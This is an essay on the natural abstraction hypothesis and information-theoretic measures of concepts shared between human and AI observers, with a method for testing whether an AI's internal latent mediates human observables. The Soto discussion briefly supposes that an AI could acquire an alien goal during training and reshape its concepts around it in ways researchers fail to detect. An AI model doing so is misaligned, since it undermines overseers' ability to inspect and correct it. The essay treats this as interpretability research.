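An observer can have all the right data and still miss a concept. Suppose two friends each send a note giving the same yes-or-no answer as a single digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Before writing, each privately flips a coin and swaps the digits if it lands heads. A reader who knows how both coins landed can work out the answer from either note, and the answer is an exact natural latent over the two notes. Without knowing how either coin landed, a reader sees two unrelated random digits. The natural latent for this reader is a constant, and no calculation on the notes will recover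 the answer.

Both readers see the same digits, so the difference between them doesn't come from their senses. They assign different joint probabilities to the two digits, as the human and the AI did for the two thermometers, which contradicts the third assumption. Redundancy therefore depends on what an observer already knows, and an AI that has read most of what people have written can apply far more knowledge to a pair of observations than any one person can.

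One commenter in the forum debate applied this view to communication. Wentworth had described two agents who study the same spreadsheet. The commenter thought it far more usual for each agent to have some data that the other lacks, in which case they may build different latents and have no language for telling each other the values. The commenter gave the example of explaining one of Wentworth's posts to a cat. Even if the cat trusted that the post was important, it would not know that a page can be read, so it could not treat this page differently from any other. A person with no background in the subject would also need a long exchange before the gist made sense. Robert Aumann's theorem, by which people with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, doesn't help here because two agents cannot compare opinions about a variable that only one of them has.

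The obstacle is smaller where the correlation is visible without special knowledge. A reply in the discussion of Soto (2024), *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, gave the example of a tree species. Trees of the same species resemble each other and interbreed, so something had to carry the information they share. People could work this out long before anyone sequenced a genome, which means they knew the latent existed without knowing its value. Someone who doesn't know the coins sees no resemblance between the coded notes, so they have no clue that a latent exists.

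### Different goals

Martín Soto's post, a written conversation with Wentworth, begins with a discussion of agents' goals. Pressure is a useful concept for creatures that care about large-scale patterns, but Soto doubted that it would be useful to an agent that cared only about the exact position of one molecule.

Wentworth answered that it would still be natural. Pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything that a measurement of the gas now can reveal about its state much later, including the molecule's position. Soto objected that knowing the pressure does not help anyone find the molecule. That is correct, but the motion is chaotic, so nothing else the agent could realistically have measured would help either. The agent's goal gives it a reason to drop the concept of pressure, but no better concept to replace it. Wentworth said that an observer's senses determine which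 distinctions it can make, and that the observer can only choose to ignore more of them.

An agent that discards pressure may have no latent that explains why two regions of gas are correlated. In that case, the fourth assumption, that the AI's latent mediates, fails.

Harwood describes two systems with the same senses but different goals. They play a game on a six-by-six board of pixels and can turn any pixel black or white. The first scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The second scores points for a white rim around a black four-by-four centre. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the rim. With unlimited memory, a system could do without these concepts by storing a separate instruction for every pixel.

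This example has some force as a counterexample to the hypothesis, but it does not affect the theorem. Each game starts from a random board, so the pixels are independent and there is no correlation for a latent to explain. The category "top half" helps the first system to act, but it does not describe any dependence between pixels.

A correlation does appear if a third party looks at finished boards without knowing which system played. The two target patterns differ in 18 of the 36 pixels, and any one of those 18 reveals the player. Both the left and right halves of the board contain some of these pixels, and the player's identity determines the whole board, so it is an exact natural latent over the two halves. One of Harwood's readers made the related point that if both systems played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. Similarly, an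 AI that has to predict people may learn which animals are kosher, a concept few minds would otherwise arrive at.

Wentworth also replied more generally that broad competence helps with many goals. In a board game where players learn the winning condition only late in the game, a good player spends the early turns gathering resources and information that would be useful under any condition. Such an agent needs many concepts and the ability to pick up new ones. It could in principle avoid natural abstractions and still predict correctly, by simulating everything at the quantum level or by training on exponentially more data, but Wentworth expects the computation or data required to make this impractical.

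Soto worried that an AI might acquire a goal involving "molecular squiggles" early in training and then reshape its concepts around that goal. Researchers might catch this by checking the AI's concepts during training, unless concepts depend so strongly on goals that researchers would need a trillion checks. Wentworth thought that a human could understand the squiggles after paying attention to them. A reader replied that this confuses forming a concept from one's own data with understanding somebody else's concept, which may rest on layers of other concepts that the learner lacks. Harwood's example of honeybees supports the reader. People can understand the dance that bees use to report the distance to flowers, but it took them years of study, and they succeeded because they had set out to understand bees.

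### What each side concedes

Soto proposed that an observer's senses fix a set of distinctions, that a natural abstraction is whatever best summarises that set, and that an observer with different senses may therefore have different natural abstractions. Wentworth replied, "Yup, that all sounds right." In reply to Harwood, he also agreed that weaker or more specialised agents will use only some of the natural abstractions around them, and that similar senses and goals will push such agents towards the same ones. But he did not accept that highly capable agents need similar goals to converge. If agents with general abilities and a shared environment failed to converge because their goals differed, he would count that against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

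Soto doubts that observer-dependence will cause much trouble in practice. Agents that can build thermal cameras are not limited to their original senses, so Soto thinks it reasonable to expect that they will end up tracking much the same things. Harwood had already allowed that the world might contain an objective set of abstractions that many systems never use, and he said Wentworth's reply had cleared up a lot. He was also interested in a suggestion from Alex Altair, a fellow researcher, that small changes in an agent's goals might change its concepts only slightly. On this view, large changes in concepts would require exponentially different goals, though nobody in the exchange could point to a proof.

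The physicist Jaynes treats total mass and total energy as real properties of the microscopic state, regardless of who measures them, and makes an exception only for entropy. Shalizi and Moore hold that nature has a definite answer to every question an observer asks, but add that "Nature has no preferred questions." Soto still wants quantitative arguments about how much two observers' questions will overlap.

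## The view that separate observers share a concept only in part

In June 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong began a series of posts that partly answers Soto's question about overlap, for observers' data but not for their goals. The series works out how much of a concept two observers can share when neither sees the other's data.

Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. Alice sees the front of an elephant, and Bob sees the back. Let X1 be Alice's feed and X2 be Bob's. Both know how the feeds are related, so Alice can guess fairly well what Bob sees. They share a joint distribution over X1 and X2, as the translation theorem requires, but each observes only their own feed.

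With an exact natural latent this would cost them nothing, because each could compute its value from their own feed. With an approximate one, Alice's feed may leave her uncertain about something that Bob's feed would settle. This missing part is her remainder, and Bob has one too:

Alice's remainder = I(L;X2|X1)

Bob's remainder = I(L;X1|X2)

The contributor concludes that two observers with different views of the world never hold exactly the same concept. If so, when an AI and people share a concept, the AI's version and the human version would each contain something the other lacks.

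### Two measures of what the feeds have in common

Mutual information measures how much two feeds share, but there may be no variable that consists of exactly the shared part. In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two ways of looking for one. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) explains both.

Gács and Körner defined common information as the entropy of the most informative variable that Alice and Bob can each compute with certainty. Karakasis and Saad give the example of two systems that label traffic at a junction. Where one system reports a car, the other reports either a sedan or an SUV, so both can work out that the object is a light vehicle. In the table of joint probabilities described earlier, the shared variable is the label of the block. Even a small chance of error in every label joins all the blocks into one,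 and the common information drops to zero.

Wyner's common information is instead the least information, I(L;X1,X2), that a latent L can carry about the two feeds together while mediating exactly between them. For the elephant, such a latent might have to include the animal's precise position and posture, some of which neither camera shows clearly.

Mutual information always lies between the two measures. All three are equal only when the variable that both observers can compute also explains all the correlation between their data. That variable is then an exact natural latent.

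The three measures of common information can differ widely even for a single noisy bit. Let X1 be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X2 be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The Gács–Körner common information is 0, because all four combinations of values are possible. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p. Wyner's common information is 0.873 bits. The best latent under Wyner's definition is a hidden bit, with X1 and X2 as separate noisy copies of it. Each copy is wrong about 5.3% of the time, because two independent errors at that rate make the copies disagree 10% of the time.

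A full explanation of this correlation therefore takes 0.342 bits more than the two observers share.

### Where the extra information goes

The extra information turns up as remainders. To see why, first split what the two feeds tell us about L into Bob's part and what Alice's feed adds:

I(L;X1,X2) = I(L;X2) + I(L;X1|X2)

The last term is Bob's remainder. Next, take what L and Alice's feed together tell us about Bob's feed, and expand it in both possible orders:

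I(X1;X2) + I(L;X2|X1) = I(L;X2) + I(X1;X2|L)

The second term on the left is Alice's remainder. Solving each equation for its remainder and adding the results cancels I(L;X2), which leaves

Alice's remainder + Bob's remainder = I(L;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|L)

This sum rule holds for any latent and any joint distribution for which the quantities are finite. Information that L carries beyond what the feeds share and correlation that L leaves unexplained both add to the remainders. A constant latent carries no information and leaves all the correlation unexplained, so the two terms involving I(X1;X2) cancel and the remainders are zero.

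If L mediates exactly, the last term is zero, and the smallest possible total is Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. For the noisy bit, the minimum is 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits for each observer.

The remainders are the errors in the weaker 2023 definition of redundancy, which allows noisy latents. The redundancy error in the uniqueness theorem is larger, because it also counts what neither observer can find out:

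H(L|X1) = I(L;X2|X1) + H(L|X1,X2)

Alice's uncertainty about the hidden bit is h(0.053), or 0.298 bits. Learning Bob's bit would remove 0.171 bits of this on average. The other 0.127 bits would remain even if they pooled their data, mostly because the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whenever their two bits differ.

### The trade-off for Gaussian observables

The contributor gets exact results by assuming that X1 and X2 are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the two is normally distributed. Their relationship then depends only on the correlation ρ, which is assumed to be positive. They share −½log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, which is 1.198 bits when ρ is 0.9.

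No informative latent can have zero remainders here unless ρ is 1. If both remainders were zero, the probabilities for L given both feeds would be the same as those given X1 alone or X2 alone. These probabilities would therefore be a function of X1 that always equals a function of X2. Karakasis and Saad note that no function of one Gaussian variable can have a correlation above ρ with a function of the other, so when ρ is below 1, functions that always agree must be constant. L would then be independent of both feeds.

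At the other extreme, L explains the whole correlation. The simplest such latent is a standard normal variable, with each feed a weighted sum of L and its own independent noise:

X1 = √ρ · L + √(1 − ρ) · N1

X2 = √ρ · L + √(1 − ρ) · N2

*Exact Common Information and Exact Channel Synthesis for Correlated Gaussian Sources* (2026) gives the same construction on a different scale, along with Wyner's common information for the pair, which is ½log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) when converted to bits. Subtracting the mutual information leaves a total remainder of log₂(1 + ρ), so each observer has

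½log₂(1 + ρ)

For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.463 bits. It rises towards half a bit as the feeds become more alike, but drops to zero when they are identical, because L can then be the feed itself. The contributor calls this drop a cliff and concludes that requiring a fully shared concept carries the largest penalty when the feeds agree almost perfectly.

Between these extremes, L can explain part of the correlation. Suppose the two feeds still have a correlation of t once L is known, so that −½log₂(1 − t²) bits of shared information remain unexplained. By the sum rule, the smallest total remainder then belongs to the latent that carries the least information. Wyner had proposed this relaxed version of his problem, and Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved it for Gaussian variables. The hard part was to prove that no non-Gaussian latent does better.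 With their formula, the least that L must carry is

½log₂[(1 + ρ)(1 − t) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + t))]

Putting this into the sum rule cancels most of the factors. The total remainder is at least log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + t)), so at least one observer must have a remainder of

½log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + t))

or more. A symmetric latent reaches this floor for both observers at once. It is the same construction as before, with correlated noise and a smaller weight on L. For ρ = 0.9 the trade-off looks like this:

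| Correlation left once L is known (t) | Shared information left unexplained (bits) | Remainder for each observer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.302 |
| 0.47 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.70 | 0.486 | 0.080 |
| 0.90 | 1.198 | 0 |

Leaving a small part of the shared information unexplained reduces the remainders sharply at first, then by less as more is left out. Leaving 4% unexplained cuts each remainder by about a third. The mediation error and the remainders are equal when t = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.47 here. As ρ approaches 1, this balanced error approaches ½log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits, so no latent over a nearly identical Gaussian pair can get all three errors much below 0.2 bits.

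These formulas change smoothly at every ρ below 1. The contributor, however, sees a sharp threshold in them, and holds that observers with a large overlap share concepts easily while those with a small or middling overlap have nothing worth sharing. When ρ is 0.5, for example, the feeds share 0.21 bits, and a full explanation leaves each observer with a remainder of 0.29 bits. As ρ falls, this remainder overtakes the shared information at about 0.62, without any abrupt change.

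The two observers' remainders can also be unequal. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and L still mediates exactly, but L correlates more strongly with Alice's feed (0.975) than with Bob's (0.923). Alice's remainder falls to 0.18 bits and Bob's rises to 0.96. An AI that built its explanation mainly around its own sensors could leave a human observer with the larger remainder.

### Concepts with several features

Two cameras watching an elephant may agree closely about its position but hardly at all about its skin texture. Sula and Gastpar show that any pair of Gaussian vectors can be rewritten as a list of mutually independent pairs, each with its own correlation. If L may leave a fixed amount of shared information unexplained, the best L lowers the residual correlation of every strongly correlated pair to the same level t and ignores pairs whose correlation is already below t.

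Suppose the correlations for the three features are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3, and t is 0.5. L then describes position and posture but not texture. Of the 2.48 bits that the feeds share, 0.48 remain unexplained, and each observer has a remainder of 0.32 bits.

The contributor predicts from this that, as observers move apart, their shared concepts will lose features one at a time instead of blurring, and suggests testing this on neural networks. The formula supports only half of the prediction, because the number of features in L changes in steps but each feature fades before it disappears. In the example, L carries 0.79 bits about posture when t is 0.5, 0.33 bits at 0.7, and none at 0.8.

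### A die rolled in two runs

The half-bit also appears outside the Gaussian model. Suppose Alice and Bob watch separate runs of rolls of the same biased die, both long and equal in length, and let L be the unknown probability of a six, which mediates exactly. If Alice also saw Bob's run, she would have twice as many rolls, and the variance of her estimate would halve. Halving the variance of a normal distribution lowers its entropy by ½log₂2, so her remainder is half a bit, however long the runs are.

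Carol's coin allows a check of the sum rule. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, a normal approximation gives 4.38 bits of information about the bias from 1,000 flips and 4.88 bits from 2,000. The two batches of 1,000 share 3.88 bits, so the remainders should add up to 4.88 − 3.88 = 1 bit. They do, because each remainder is 4.88 − 4.38 = 0.5 bits.

The half-bit comes from one unknown number. A six-sided die can have five such numbers, because the probabilities of five faces determine the sixth. If all five are unknown, each observer's remainder is about 2.5 bits.

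It also depends on the runs being equally long. If Alice sees 1,000 flips of the coin and Bob sees 99,000, Alice's remainder is ½log₂100, or 3.3 bits, while Bob's is about 0.007. An AI with a hundred times as much data as a person would gain almost nothing from the person's data.

### Whether half a bit matters

For a measured quantity, half a bit is a modest loss of precision. If the coin is close to fair, Alice can estimate its bias from 1,000 flips with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and adding Bob's 1,000 flips would reduce this to 1.1. With a million flips each, the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.035 percentage points. The remainder is half a bit in both cases, but with more flips it concerns finer digits of the bias.

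The cliff looks much less dramatic when measured by Alice's error in estimating L. In the Gaussian model, her standard error is √(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.9, she knows L to within about 0.32, and Bob's feed would improve this to 0.23. When ρ is 0.9999, the figures are 0.010 and 0.007. As the feeds converge, her remainder in bits rises slightly, but her error shrinks towards zero. Near-perfect agreement is a problem only for someone who needs L to more digits than either camera can provide.

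In the die example, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* requires only that either set of rolls give an estimate of "reasonable precision", and an error of 1.6 points is reasonable for most purposes.

Half a bit of remaining uncertainty would be serious for a yes-or-no concept, because it is the uncertainty of someone who is wrong 11% of the time. But the remaining uncertainty is usually much smaller for a yes-or-no question about a well-measured quantity. Someone who sees Carol's second batch, for example, has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result in her first.

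A concept of many bits can contain one precise number or many rough ones, and the remainder matters more in the second case. If two observers share 20 bits about a single quantity, a remainder of half a bit is only 2.5% of that. If they share 120 bits spread over 100 independent features, each with a correlation of 0.9, a full explanation leaves each observer with a remainder of 46 bits. Entropy gives harmless and dangerous details the same weight, so this figure doesn't measure how important the remainder is.

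### How far the Gaussian case generalises

The sum rule holds generally, so every pair of observables has some trade-off between mediation and remainders. But according to *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020), no explicit formula for the trade-off curve, which is given by the relaxed Wyner problem, was known for most distributions. Even for the noisy bit, only a bound and a conjecture were known.

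What we know about the noisy bit shows that the cliff isn't universal. Karakasis and Saad point out that Wyner's common information approaches 1 bit as the two copies become identical, and so does the mutual information. The remainders therefore shrink smoothly to zero. With a full explanation, each observer's remainder is 0.171 bits when 10% of the copies are wrong and 0.035 bits when 1% are wrong. It is at most about 0.21 bits at any error rate.

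The same is true of any observable with finitely many values. Let L be X1, which always mediates. Alice then has no remainder, and Bob's is H(X1|X2), his uncertainty about her feed, which goes to zero as the feeds become identical. The argument fails for Gaussian variables because X1 has infinitely many digits, so Bob's uncertainty about it is infinite unless the feeds match perfectly. Real cameras record a finite number of brightness levels, and the cliff disappears once the noise is small compared with the gap between levels. When the noise is much larger than that gap, the Gaussian formulas can still be a good approximation.

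Adding observers can widen the gap between the two classical measures, because it can only reduce what every observer can compute and increase what a full explanation must contain. Karakasis and Saad describe three variables in which each pair has one component in common but no component belongs to all three, like three cameras whose fields of view overlap only two at a time. Each pair of observers can agree exactly about its own overlap, but there is nothing that all three can compute. A latent that explains all the correlations must include all three overlaps.

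### Whether an AI's concepts must have a remainder

The contributor's conclusion about AI is too strong because it covers "any" shared concept. Alice and Bob can both tell whether there is an elephant in the room, so the remainder of that concept is close to zero, though the concept doesn't explain everything their feeds have in common, such as where the elephant is standing. A large remainder is unavoidable only for a latent that has to account for nearly all of a noisy correlation, and people often manage with concepts that account for much less.

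The word "concept" also covers two different things here, a variable and the evidence about its value. Alice and Bob both have the bias of the die as a variable in their models and mean the same thing by it, but they have different evidence about its value. If Bob tells Alice how many sixes he saw in how many rolls, her remainder disappears without any change to her concept. Similarly, a person who shares a concept with an AI but has less data could make up the difference by asking, if the AI answers honestly and in terms the person understands.

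Remainders become a problem for translation if one side wants a guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell bound the uncertainty in a translation by the full redundancy error, and H(L|X1) is infinite when L is a continuous quantity that Alice knows only approximately. Rounding L makes the error finite but brings back the trade-off between coarse and fine divisions from the coin example. Lorell's proof that deterministic latents can replace noisy ones doesn't give a useful guarantee at this level of error. The balanced Gaussian latent for ρ = 0.9 has a total error of 0.55 bits, and multiplying this by even the improved factor of 96 gives a bound of 53 bits, far above the 1.2 bits of error for a constant latent.

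In another respect, the remainder understates how much two observers can differ. If the elephant has a wound that only Bob's camera can see, and nothing in Alice's feed is correlated with it, the simplest explanation of the correlation between the feeds leaves out the wound. The wound then adds nothing to either remainder, although it may be the most important thing in the room. An AI with sensors that people lack could know many such things.

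Finally, the calculation assumes that Alice and Bob already agree about how their feeds are related. Neither could learn this from one feed alone. The methods that Karakasis and Saad survey for recovering a common factor all start from samples of both views recorded at once. For a human and an AI, these samples would be recordings from the AI's sensors paired with what people observed at the same moment.

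## When the AI's data are finer than the human's

In the elephant example, each camera misses something that the other records. An AI's data may instead contain everything the human sees and more, as a list of molecular positions and velocities contains everything a thermometer responds to. Call the AI's observables Y1 and Y2 and the human's X1 and X2. Each of the human's observables is then a coarse-graining of the corresponding AI observable:

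X1 = g1(Y1), X2 = g2(Y2)

Translation still works here, but only from the AI's latent to the human's.

### From fine data to coarse data

Let M be an AI latent that mediates between Y1 and Y2, and let T be a human latent that X1 and X2 each determine. Either condition may hold only approximately.

M mediates between the human's observables at least as well as it does between the AI's:

I(X1;X2|M) ≤ I(Y1;Y2|M)

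This is because processing data never adds information about something else. If X1 gives someone who knows M any information about X2, then Y1 gives them at least as much information about Y2.

T, for its part, is at least as redundant over the AI's observables as over the human's:

H(T|Y1) ≤ H(T|X1) and H(T|Y2) ≤ H(T|X2)

Anyone who has Y1 can compute X1 from it and then do whatever the human does with X1.

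So M mediates between X1 and X2, T is redundant over them, and the uniqueness theorem gives

H(T|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(T|X1) + H(T|X2)

By the first inequality, replacing I(X1;X2|M) with the AI's own mediation error I(Y1;Y2|M) can only loosen this bound. The bound therefore still holds, with no extra term for the added detail in the AI's data.

The theorem also applies directly to Y1 and Y2 if all three errors are measured on them. But its conclusion can fail if we combine the smaller mediation error from the coarse data with the smaller redundancy errors from the fine data. For example, suppose Y1 and Y2 both record the same coin flip, while X1 and X2 come from the human's two broken instruments, which always show zero. Let T be the flip and M a constant. The mediation error over X1 and X2 is zero, and so are the redundancy errors over Y1 and Y2, but M leaves one bit of uncertainty about T.

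The AI's model implies probabilities for X1 and X2 through g1 and g2, and only these probabilities have to match the human's. The human doesn't need any beliefs about molecules.

Real instruments also add errors, so a thermometer reading is not strictly a function of the gas. The bound over X1 and X2 still holds if the instruments' errors are independent of each other and of everything in the AI's model. It can fail if the errors have a common cause. For example, two thermometers on the same faulty power supply may both read three degrees high on some days, and the human could form a concept of this shared fault. An AI that tracks only the gas has no latent that determines that concept.

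### Two thermometers in a gas

Suppose the AI tracks every atom in two distant regions of a gas, each containing 10²⁰ atoms. The human has a digital thermometer in each region. Each thermometer has an independent random error of about 0.01 °C, and its display cuts off the reading after tenths of a degree. Let T be the number of whole degrees on the first display.

The first display determines T exactly. The second leaves 0.063 bits of uncertainty about T, because the two readings occasionally fall on opposite sides of a whole degree. So if the AI's latent mediates perfectly, H(T|M) is at most 0.063 bits, and someone who computes T from the latent will be wrong at most about 3% of the time. If T included the tenths, the bound would rise to 0.62 bits, because the two displays differ in their last digit about 11% of the time.

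The AI's latent could be the temperature, a complete record of one region, or the history of all the gas between the two regions, which Wentworth and Lorell also mention as a mediator. Each determines T to within the bound. A review of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post gives the example of an AI with so much computing power that it replaces the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of tree types. Such an AI still has the information in the original concept, but a person inspecting its model may not find it in a convenient form.

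Measuring the mediation error on the displays is usually better than measuring it on the atoms. If each atom contributed a billionth of a bit of unexplained dependence between the regions, the total over 10²⁰ atoms would be 100 billion bits, and the bound over Y1 and Y2 would be useless. The error on the displays can't exceed the entropy of one display, which is at most 6.6 bits over a ten-degree range. The error may be close to zero if the unexplained dependence comes from faint sound waves that neither thermometer registers.

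### What the human's data leave out

If the AI's latent mediates between Y1 and Y2, it also mediates between the coarser X1 and X2. If X1 and X2 each determine the human's latent, then Y1 and Y2 each determine it too. Translation into human terms needs mediation by the AI's latent and redundancy of the human's, and both properties carry over to the other observer's data. Translation into the AI's terms would need the human's latent to mediate between Y1 and Y2, and X1 and X2 each to determine the AI's latent, but neither has to be true.

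In the gas, the energy of the atoms in either region determines the temperature to within about 0.00000002 °C. The AI could therefore use the temperature, rounded to the nearest millionth of a degree, as a latent, and the two regions would rarely give different values. This latent contains about 17 bits that no one could calculate from the human's displays.

The review of the 2023 post describes the same difficulty in physics simulations. Suppose a researcher runs a fast, simple model of some molecules and wants to switch to a slow, detailed one when an interesting interaction begins. The researcher can copy the variables that both models contain, such as the positions of the atoms, but has to fill in the rest from prior probabilities.

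Finer data can also lead to a new way of classifying things. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Daniel Filan asked about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that whales lie at the edge of the fish cluster and also belong with the mammals. Once biologists could read genomes, classification by descent became more useful for most purposes, though a whale's body shape is still easier to understand by comparing it with a fish. Someone who sees only bodies can't read the genome from them. Someone who has both kinds of data can still work out which animals are fish-shaped, but may seldom use that concept.

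A natural latent can also stop being one when the data become finer or coarser. Suppose the AI sees two batches of 1,000 flips of Carol's coin, and the human sees only the first flip of each batch. The coin's bias, suitably rounded, is roughly a natural latent for the AI, but the human has no useful natural latent. Finer data can also stop the human's latent from being natural if they reveal a correlation it does not explain, such as one caused by sound waves in the gas. The human's latent is then still redundant over the AI's data but no longer mediates. This does not affect the one-way result, which needs mediation only from the AI's latent.

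### The same data in different groups

The derivation assumes that X1 depends only on Y1 and X2 only on Y2. Without this assumption, the guarantee can fail even if the AI sees everything the human sees and agrees with the human on every probability.

Suppose sensors in a building report four yes-or-no facts:

- a: room 1 is warm
- b: room 2 is warm
- c: room 1 is humid
- d: room 2 is humid

One heating system serves both rooms, so a always equals b. Apart from this, the facts are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false.

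The human groups the facts by room, so X1 = (a, c) and X2 = (b, d). The two rooms have one bit in common, whether the heating is on, and this bit is an exact natural latent. The AI groups the same facts by type, so Y1 = (a, b) and Y2 = (c, d). Temperature and humidity are independent, so an empty latent mediates perfectly between them. The empty latent gives no information about whether the heating is on, which is the human's latent.

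The Gács–Körner common information, the most literal reading of "the thing they share" (see *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*), is 1 bit for the human's groups and 0 for the AI's. X1 takes one fact from Y1 and another from Y2, so it is not a coarse-graining of either, and the first inequality no longer applies. The AI still knows about the heating, since its model of Y1 has to include the fact that a equals b. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a latent for knowledge contained in the model of a single observable.

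In the AXRP interview, Filan raised the similar case of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth said that different directions can give different abstractions. If X1 is the house, the information it shares with X2 is the television episode when X2 is the air in the first beam, and the heart rates when X2 is the air in the second. An AI that compared the house only with the first beam would not need a latent for the heart rates.

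One remedy is to require that all four facts be independent of one another once the AI's latent is known. The latent then mediates across every grouping, because the dependence between any two groups is part of the total dependence among the facts. In the building, such a latent must include whether the heating is on.

This requirement is too strict for many larger systems. Neighbouring molecules in a liquid push on one another, and a latent that explained every such interaction might have to be nearly a full record of the liquid. Observables that lie far apart avoid this problem, but each must also be large enough for redundancy. Estimating the temperature of a gas from the kinetic energy of a single atom gives a typical error of 82%, and reducing this to 1% takes about 6,700 atoms. An AI that treats each atom as a separate observable will therefore not find the temperature in any one of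 them.

### A sensor for what the human infers

People infer the temperature of the gas from two thermometer readings, but an AI might have a sensor that measures it directly. If the sensor is accurate, its output makes temperature an observable in the AI's model. The two readings are independent given that output, so the AI needs no latent to explain why they match.

The theorem still applies if S counts as part of the mediator:

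H(T|M,S) ≤ I(X1;X2|M,S) + H(T|X1) + H(T|X2)

M and S together determine the human's latent to within this bound. M alone may contain no information about the latent, because I(X1;X2|M) can be as large as the whole correlation between the readings.

Sometimes the AI needs both its latents and its sensor logs to work out a quantity. For example, the voltage from a thermocouple depends on the difference between the temperature at its tip and the temperature at a reference point. Suppose the AI puts the tip in a gas, records the voltage as S, and keeps an estimate M of the reference temperature. It can calculate the difference from S and add it to M to get the temperature of the gas. But M alone is unrelated to the gas, and S alone is a poor guide to its temperature if the reference temperature varies widely. A researcher who searched only the AI's latents or only the sensor logs would therefore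 not find the gas temperature.

This is easy to fix when the researcher knows about the sensor and can include its output in the search. It is much harder when the AI has thousands of inputs and nobody knows which ones it relies on, or when the AI uses a reading and then discards it.

### Knowing every molecule

Suppose the AI has measured the position and velocity of every molecule in both regions. It is then certain of X1 and X2, so there is no correlation left to explain and a constant latent mediates between them. The theorem still holds, because T is also constant under the AI's probabilities. But the human is still uncertain about the temperature, so the two no longer assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2. The AI can make its predictions without a concept of temperature.

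Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect with complete knowledge of this kind, for which nothing would be uncertain. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) notes that this intellect was not his main point. Within two pages, he wrote that the path of a molecule of air is as strictly determined as a planet's orbit and differs from it only because of our ignorance. We use probability to deal with that ignorance.

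Filan asked Wentworth why an observer in a deterministic world should be ignorant of anything. Wentworth replied that instruments have limited precision. An observer with a ruler cannot see whether a billiard ball is one nanometre to the left, so many different arrangements of balls on the table look the same. Each collision then roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction.

More precise instruments help little against growth of this kind. If the error doubles with each collision, an instrument a thousand times more precise lets its user track the molecules for only ten more collisions, or about 1.5 nanoseconds in ordinary air.

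Filan then argued that if later positions depend so sensitively on earlier ones, every ball is measuring the table's past very precisely, and an observer made of atoms should be doing the same. Wentworth answered that each object measures only a few very specific things. Suppose the first ten binary digits of a system's state depend on one more digit of its initial state at every step. After a hundred steps they depend on more than a hundred initial digits, but they can carry only ten bits of information about them.

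*Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, a forum post, makes a related calculation for a function chosen at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit. Suppose an observer knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits. The 2⁵⁰ remaining possibilities split almost exactly evenly between the two outputs, so the observer has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the answer. Even five missing input bits leave the observer with only about 0.02 bits on average. The laws of physics aren't random functions, so this is an analogy, but it shows how a tiny gap in an observer's knowledge can make an outcome almost unpredictable.

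Energy is an exception because an isolated gas conserves it, so collisions do not magnify an error in measuring it. The post concludes that even a superintelligence would track the energy of a gas and treat the molecular details as random. AI Impacts, a research group, also uses chaos to argue that no intelligence could become very skilled at some forecasting tasks. *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (Vastola, 2020) adds quantum mechanics and the physical limits of computation to the obstacles that Laplace's intellect would face.

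Size is another obstacle. Wentworth pointed out that an observer is part of the world and contains far too few atoms to record the state of everything else. Even the 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits in Shalizi and Moore's cubic centimetre of argon would fill about 80 billion gigabytes. Filan wondered whether the universe might have begun in a state simple enough to describe briefly, but they did not pursue the question. A short description would not help much in practice, because the observer would have to simulate everything that has happened since.

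Chaos is a good reason to expect an AI to track energy over long periods, but it doesn't make the AI's knowledge the same as the human's. Chaos removes the advantage of better instruments only for quantities that aren't conserved. If the AI has measured the temperature to a millionth of a degree and the human to a tenth, that difference in precision will last as long as the gas remains isolated. The chaos argument also doesn't cover things whose details persist, such as a document or a genome. An AI can read every letter or base, and the information will still be correct next year.

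A more general reply is that an AI has to deal with systems it hasn't measured yet. Knowing every molecule in one container reveals almost nothing about the temperature of the next. Before the AI measures the next container, it is uncertain about both of its regions but expects their temperatures to match, so a latent has a correlation to explain. Similarly, an AI that has read both halves of one contract has nothing left to predict about it, but it will need to know what contracts have in common to predict the second half of another from the first. The theorem should therefore use the AI's probabilities from before it sees the particular case.

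This reply is convincing only if the AI faces new cases, and an AI that controls a single, fully monitored machine may never face any.

### Checking the AI's latent

Relying on the one-way result requires checking that the AI's latent mediates between X1 and X2 as the human groups them. Checking mediation between the AI's own groups is not enough, because the empty latent in the building example passes that check perfectly. Passing it is also unnecessary, because the latent in the gas example can leave sound waves unexplained if the thermometers can't detect them.

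A researcher can test a candidate M, such as a set of activations in a neural network, by running the AI on many cases and recording M, X1 and X2 each time. The researcher then trains one model to predict X2 from M and another to predict X2 from M and X1 together. If both models are good, the difference between their average scores, in bits, estimates the mediation error:

I(X1;X2|M) = H(X2|M) − H(X2|M,X1)

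In the building example, when M is empty, adding X1 improves the prediction by one bit, so the candidate fails. In the thermocouple example, M fails on its own but passes once the researcher adds the voltage.

Weak prediction models can mislead in either direction. If the first model misses information in M, X1 will seem to add information, making a good mediator look bad. If the second model makes poor use of X1, a bad mediator will look good.

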